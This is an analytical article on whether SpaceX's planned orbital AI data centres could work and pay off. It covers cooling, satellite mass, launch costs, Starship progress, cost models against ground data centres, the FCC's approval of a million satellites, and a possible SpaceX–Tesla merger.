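Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that satellites of the size SpaceX wants will work soon. A former NASA engineer who is also an expert on Google's cloud AI goes further and calls data centres in space fundamentally flawed, according to a summary in Feedbagel's *Google's Project Suncatcher*, but that overstates the engineering problems.

One reason is that no one has had to remove much heat in space. The main cooling system of the International Space Station can shed about 70 kilowatts. A single AI1 would have to shed twice as much, without astronauts to fix leaks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the station's radiators run close to freezing point, and a radiator at 60 °C emits about twice as much per square metre. Seven AI1s could also provide a megawatt between them, so it doesn't have to come from one spacecraft.

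The demonstrations are also tiny compared with the plans. AI1 would have 150 times the power of Google's prototype, which can't keep even one chip running. But SpaceX has already built thousands of satellites, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the panels of a current Starlink satellite produce about 28 kilowatts, roughly a fifth of AI1's planned power.

The objection that the whole system has to work together for years is harder to answer. A chip that passes a beam test still depends on its pumps, power supply, memory and software, and each added protection uses weight or power that could have gone to computing. Only a long flight can test this, so a short demonstration like Google's haiku would not answer the objection. Kyber Galaxy's first launch could begin a long test in 2027 if SpaceX runs the system near full power.

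## Would computing in orbit be worth its cost?

Computing in orbit would not be worth its cost at today's prices. According to the most detailed public estimate, running a chip in orbit costs about four times as much as running it on the ground. The gap could close in the 2030s, but only if SpaceX makes both its launches and its satellites much cheaper. Musk's target for Dojo 3 would also require about 1,000 flights a year of Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, which flew four times between May and November 2026.

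### The case for orbit

The main argument for computing in orbit is that AI companies may run out of places on Earth to power their chips. American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and could use 325 to 580 in 2028, according to projections cited in *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Average demand would rise by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts each year. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), which presents a cost model by SemiAnalysis, says a new data centre can wait five to seven years for a grid connection. Developers can burn gas on site instead, but turbines are scarce and air permits take time.

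According to SemiWiki, Musk argues more broadly that a terawatt of chips can't run on Earth because the US grid has a capacity of about 0.5 terawatts. That figure is actually the country's average output, and its power stations could produce more than twice as much if they all ran at once. The argument also applies only to a terawatt of chips, which nobody can make yet. It is much weaker for the 10 gigawatts a year that Musk wants from Dojo 3, although even that is more than the projected annual growth of all American data centres.

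Computers in orbit would also get near-constant sunlight and need no land. Terafab's website lists seven kinds of cost for computing on Earth, including land, permits and cooling, but four for computing in space. A shorter list does not necessarily mean a lower total cost, and the list for space omits cooling even though satellites need large radiators.

Free sunlight would save only a small share of the cost of computing. Nishball and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips that draws 30.5 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $21,000 a year. Owning and running the cluster on the ground costs about $333,000 a year, so free electricity would save about 6%.

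The better reason to compute in orbit would be to get power sooner. But Nishball and colleagues find that data-centre capacity and power currently exceed what AI companies need, while advanced chips and HBM are in short supply. Computing in orbit would make that shortage slightly worse, because satellites need spare chips.

Companies that can't get a grid connection could also build their own solar farms. To supply one kilowatt around the clock, a sunny site needs roughly five kilowatts of panels and enough batteries for the night, which together cost perhaps $10,000. In Nishball and colleagues' example, the satellite and its launch cost about $100,000 per kilowatt, excluding the chips. A solar farm supplying one gigawatt would cover around 100 square kilometres and need backup for cloudy weeks, so land and permits are a bigger problem than the price of energy.

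### How much SpaceX would have to launch

Terafab's website lists targets of more than one terawatt of solar power and 10 million tonnes launched to orbit each year. Dividing the power by the mass gives 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 10 kg for each kilowatt of computing.

Everything on the satellite has to fit within those 10 kg per kilowatt. Kyber Galaxy, the orbital version of Nvidia's rack, weighs about 2.2 kg per kilowatt if it draws as much power as the Earth version. That leaves less than 8 kg for everything else. Turyshev calculates that the solar panels, batteries and radiators alone would weigh 29.4 kg per kilowatt, and the whole spacecraft 34 to 59 kg. His panels are larger than a simple physics calculation would require because they lose output with age and have to power the rest of the spacecraft.

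Published costs imply two other estimates of satellite mass. Nishball and colleagues estimate that launching their 30.5-kilowatt cluster would cost $1.6 million. At their Falcon 9 price of $1,400–1,800 per kg, that implies a satellite of about one tonne. Google's Suncatcher paper implies about 20 kg per kilowatt if a satellite lasts five years, but bases this on Starlink broadband satellites, which don't have to cool a rack of AI chips.

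| Source | Computing or solar power per tonne |
|---|---|
| Terafab's website | 100 kW |
| Google's paper (implied) | 50 kW |
| Nishball and colleagues (implied) | 30 kW |
| Turyshev | 17–29 kW |

Musk's figure is therefore two to six times as good as anyone else's. SpaceX may achieve some of that improvement with thinner panels and hotter radiators, but the figure is still a target.

The difference matters for the number of flights. If each Starship carries 100 tonnes, the targets require:

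| New computing per year | Flights at Musk's 100 kW per tonne | Flights at Turyshev's 17–29 kW per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW (Musk's minimum for SI7/Dojo 3) | 1,000 | 3,400–5,900 |
| 100 GW (SI8/Dojo 4) | 10,000 | 34,000–59,000 |
| 1 TW (Terafab) | 100,000 | 340,000–590,000 |

SemiWiki gives 50,000 flights a year for the terawatt, or one every ten minutes, which assumes that each Starship carries 200 tonnes.

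Even the 10 gigawatts in the first row would require launching 100,000 tonnes, which would take about 50 years of Starlink launches at the 2026 rate. SpaceX flew its 50th Starlink mission of 2026 on 30 May, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). At that pace it would fly about 120 in the year, putting about 2,000 tonnes in orbit, since a Falcon 9 carries roughly 17 tonnes of Starlink satellites. Other launches add to this, but SpaceX says it launches about 90% of the mass the world sends to orbit, and most of its flights are for Starlink.

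### How far along is Starship?

Boyle reports that SpaceX cut short Starship's first orbital flight, in September, after nearly two orbits. During the flight, one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early.

The next flight, on 13 November, went better. The upper stage released 26 Starlink satellites, spent most of a day in orbit and returned to Texas, where the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster but diverted it into the sea because of safety concerns, according to Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026).

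Catching the upper stage matters a great deal for cost because Starship can be cheap only if SpaceX reuses both stages many times with little work in between. Falcon 9 throws its upper stage away on every flight, and until November SpaceX had never recovered any upper stage in a condition to fly again. It now has to show that it can fly one repeatedly without replacing the heat shield or engines, and a single catch is little evidence of that.

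Musk said in February that SpaceX would launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing a year within five years. In May, the company's filing for its stock market listing set a goal of 100 gigawatts a year "over time". In *America Unpacked #11*, leonliao expects launch capacity to limit AI in space to a few gigawatts within five years. That forecast is much more plausible, because even 180 Starship flights a year would carry only 1.8 gigawatts at Musk's figure for weight per kilowatt.

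### What launch has to cost

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google estimate that launch stops being prohibitively expensive at $200 per kg. At that price, they estimate, launching a Starlink-type satellite would cost about $810 a year per kilowatt of its power, spread over its lifetime. American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt for electricity. At the Falcon 9 price in Nishball and colleagues' model, launch would cost about $6,500 a year per kilowatt.

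The paper compares only launch costs with electricity costs, so it doesn't establish that orbital computing would break even at this price, although people sometimes cite it that way. It leaves out the cost of building the satellite and states that it is not a full economic analysis. For satellites with less power for their weight, its estimate rises as high as $7,500 even at $200 per kg.

They expect launch to reach $200 per kg around 2035 if prices keep falling by 20% each time the total mass SpaceX has launched doubles. That would take about 180 Starship flights a year. With about 70% fewer flights, the price would be about $300. They also estimate SpaceX's own costs at $60 per kg or less if it reuses each Starship's components ten times. SpaceX would pay only these costs to launch its own satellites, so it could reach the threshold before outside customers do.

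*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* is critical of the idea overall but agrees that launch could become affordable. At Musk's figures of 10 kg per kilowatt and $200 per kg, launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion. At the same price per kg, Turyshev's weights would bring the cost to $7–12 billion. For comparison, Nishball and colleagues' figures imply a cost of roughly $13 billion for the ground facility without its chips.

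Turyshev calculates that if a satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, building and launching it can cost only $250–1,000 per kg in total before a data centre on Earth becomes cheaper. Falcon 9's public price for launch alone is about $3,400 per kg. Turyshev's limit doesn't account for communications, running costs or the satellite's shorter life.

He considers orbit more promising for some narrower uses. A satellite that photographs the Earth can process its images on board and send down only the results, which saves scarce radio or laser capacity. A broadband satellite could run small AI jobs with the power and links it already has. These uses don't have to be cheaper than an ordinary data centre, but they need far less than 10 gigawatts a year.

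### The full comparison

Nishball and colleagues' model covers the chips, the satellite or building, the launch, financing and operation. With 2026 technology, a B300 costs $8.64 an hour in orbit and $2.37 on the ground. Spare chips and downtime raise these costs to $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground. In the model, 3–6% of the chips in a ground cluster need human attention each year.

The effect of each assumption can be estimated from the model's capital costs. The 16 chips and their servers cost about $1.0 million in either place. In orbit, the satellite adds $1.5 million and the launch $1.6 million, while the ground facility adds only $0.4 million. The satellite lasts five years and the ground facility 15. If the chips last five years in both places, the annual capital costs without interest are:

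Orbit: ($1.0m + $1.5m + $1.6m) / 5 = $820,000

Ground: $1.0m / 5 + $0.4m / 15 ≈ $227,000

Orbit costs 3.6 times as much, the same ratio as in the full model before spares.

| Change to the assumptions | Cost in orbit relative to the ground |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 times |
| Satellite costs half as much to build | 3.0 times |
| 100 kW per tonne instead of 30 | 2.6 times |
| Launch at $200 per kg | 2.4 times |
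| Free launch | 2.2 times |
| Satellite lasts 15 years, with new chips every five at no extra cost | 1.8 times |
| Launch at $200 per kg, and satellite at half the cost | 1.7 times |

Lifetime makes a bigger difference than any other single change. On Earth, a company can replace old chips with better ones after five years and keep the building, power supply and cooling. In orbit it has to throw away working solar panels and radiators along with the old chips. Robots might one day replace chips in orbit, but nobody has shown that they can do it cheaply. Keeping the old chips for 15 years wouldn't solve the problem, because newer ones would do far more work with the same power.

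Of the changes SpaceX is pursuing, cheaper launch helps most. But even with free launch, computing in orbit would cost more than twice as much as on the ground, so Starship alone can't make it competitive. To match the cost on the ground, after counting the savings on electricity, SpaceX would have to build and launch this one-tonne satellite for about $240,000. At $200 per kg for launch, that leaves $40 per kg for construction, compared with $1,500 in the model. At Musk's 100 kilowatts per tonne, the satellite would weigh only 305 kg, so SpaceX could spend about $590 per kg to build it. That is still very low for a spacecraft, though mass production has reduced the cost of Starlink satellites.

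In Nishball and colleagues' main scenario, launch, solar panels and radiators all become much cheaper. Computing in orbit costs only about 30% more than on the ground by the early 2030s, and the same by around 2040. In a second scenario, named after Musk, the growth of ground data centres peaks in 2028 and stays low for decades, while Terafab greatly expands chip production. The costs nearly match by the early 2030s. When orbit becomes competitive therefore depends heavily on how difficult it becomes to build on Earth, which SpaceX can't control. Both scenarios are deliberately optimistic about demand for AI and assume that engineers largely solve the radiation and reliability problems.

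### What kind of chip would help?

Nishball and colleagues expect operators to use smaller, efficient chips like Tesla's in orbit instead of B300s. Efficiency would matter most. In their example, the satellite and launch cost about $20,000 a year per kilowatt, while a ground facility and its electricity cost about $1,600. A chip that does twice as much work per watt halves the number of satellites needed for the same computing, so it saves far more money in orbit than on Earth.

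A low price, such as the tenth of Nvidia's price that Musk has suggested for SI5, matters much less. If the chips and servers in the example cost a tenth as much for the same power, the cluster would be cheaper in both places, but orbit would cost about 14 times as much as the ground instead of 3.6, because nearly all the money spent on the orbital cluster would go to the satellite and launch. Dojo 3 makes sense in orbit only if it does more work per watt than the Nvidia chips SpaceX can buy, and Tesla has published no figure for that.

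### Permission for a million satellites

SpaceX already has the main American permission it needs. It applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates satellite radio, approved this on 25 November (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The constellation is called Starmind. Its satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*).

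The approval allows SpaceX to build the constellation, but the deadlines are too generous to show that it can do so soon. SpaceX has to deploy one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. At 100 kilowatts each, the first 10% would total 10 gigawatts, the amount Musk wants to launch every year with Dojo 3.

The licence wouldn't cover Terafab's long-term goal of adding a terawatt a year. A million satellites with 100 to 150 kilowatts each would provide 100 to 150 gigawatts, so meeting the goal would take 7 to 10 million new satellites annually.

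Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed SpaceX's application, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). Amazon has a commercial interest because it is building a rival broadband constellation. The astronomers say the satellites will undermine decades of federal investment in observatories, Smith reports. The Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, asked for a thorough environmental review. The FCC replied that astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

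Collisions and re-entry are harder to dismiss, because they could also raise SpaceX's costs. Estimates of how many satellites low orbits can hold range from about 100,000 to more than a million, according to Nishball and colleagues, and dawn–dusk orbits have room for far fewer. If each satellite lasts five years, a full constellation of one million would need 200,000 replacements a year, and as many old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere. Musk puts each satellite's weight at about one tonne, so about 200,000 tonnes of material would re-enter each year.

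### Would SpaceX pay Tesla?

Tesla would design the chips, while SpaceX would build, launch and run the satellites. SpaceX also owns the AI business that could use them, the former xAI. Orbital data centres were a main reason for buying it, according to Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?*

SpaceX, which went public this year, nearly tripled its AI revenue to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, overtaking Starlink's revenue (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Sources of AI revenue included leasing computing power, the Grok chatbot and the newly acquired coding company Cursor. This growth is evidence of strong demand for AI computing, but it came from computers on the ground.

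At the prices in the SemiAnalysis example, chips and servers for 10 gigawatts would cost about $330 billion a year, roughly eleven times SpaceX's current annual rate of AI revenue. At a tenth of those prices, they would cost $33 billion. So SpaceX could hardly afford Musk's plan without cheap chips, even though they don't make orbit more competitive with the ground. SpaceX also has to help pay for Terafab. The $16.8 billion that it and Tesla plan to spend there together is only an initial sum, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026).

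No contract under which SpaceX would pay Tesla for Dojo 3 has come to light. *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), describes other ties between the companies, including a stake and a supply contract. Without a published price for the chips, Tesla's shareholders can't tell whether Dojo 3 would earn them money or whether they would be paying to develop a product for SpaceX. Musk has a conflict of interest because he runs both companies and owns a larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla, so he would gain overall if Tesla charged too little. SpaceX plans to launch Nvidia racks in 2027, and the price it is willing to pay an outside supplier for them could give Tesla's board a useful benchmark.

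### The possible merger

The boards of SpaceX and Tesla have each formed a special committee. SpaceX's is evaluating a merger, while Tesla says only that its committee is exploring a deeper relationship, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Musk has called a merger "a good idea". Sriram and Roy (2026) report in *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom* that a merger would create a company worth about $3.5 trillion and pay shareholders in stock.

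*特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said at the shareholder meeting on 3 December that Tesla and SpaceX had made progress but had no merger agreement and couldn't guarantee one. Investors' main concern is the exchange ratio, which sets how many shares in the combined company they would get for each Tesla share. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) argues that everyone except Musk would end up with a smaller share. Because the combined company would be larger, a smaller percentage would be a loss for Tesla shareholders only if the ratio undervalued Tesla.

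Experts disagree about how much power Tesla's shareholders have over a merger with SpaceX. *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk* (Chittum, 2026) considers them the main obstacle, while legal experts quoted by The Business Times (2026) in *Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* say that those who object could do little. Both can be right, because shareholders can block a deal together but have few options individually. A merger needs the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares (EconoTimes, *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled*, 2026), so shares that nobody votes count against it. A new Tesla programme is therefore important because it automatically votes participating small investors' shares the way the board recommends, and US regulators cleared it in September (Lambert, *Tesla (TSLA) wins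 SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, 2026).

Cape Fear Advisors found that $30 billion of credit agreements Tesla's lenders signed on 29 September also allow Tesla to combine with a company Musk controls if it has held two investment-grade credit ratings for 90 days.

A merger would largely end the dispute over what SpaceX should pay for Dojo 3, because one company would own the chips, rockets and satellites. It would also expose Tesla's shareholders to the whole cost of orbital computing. Today their risk is mostly limited to the chip's design and Tesla's part of Terafab.
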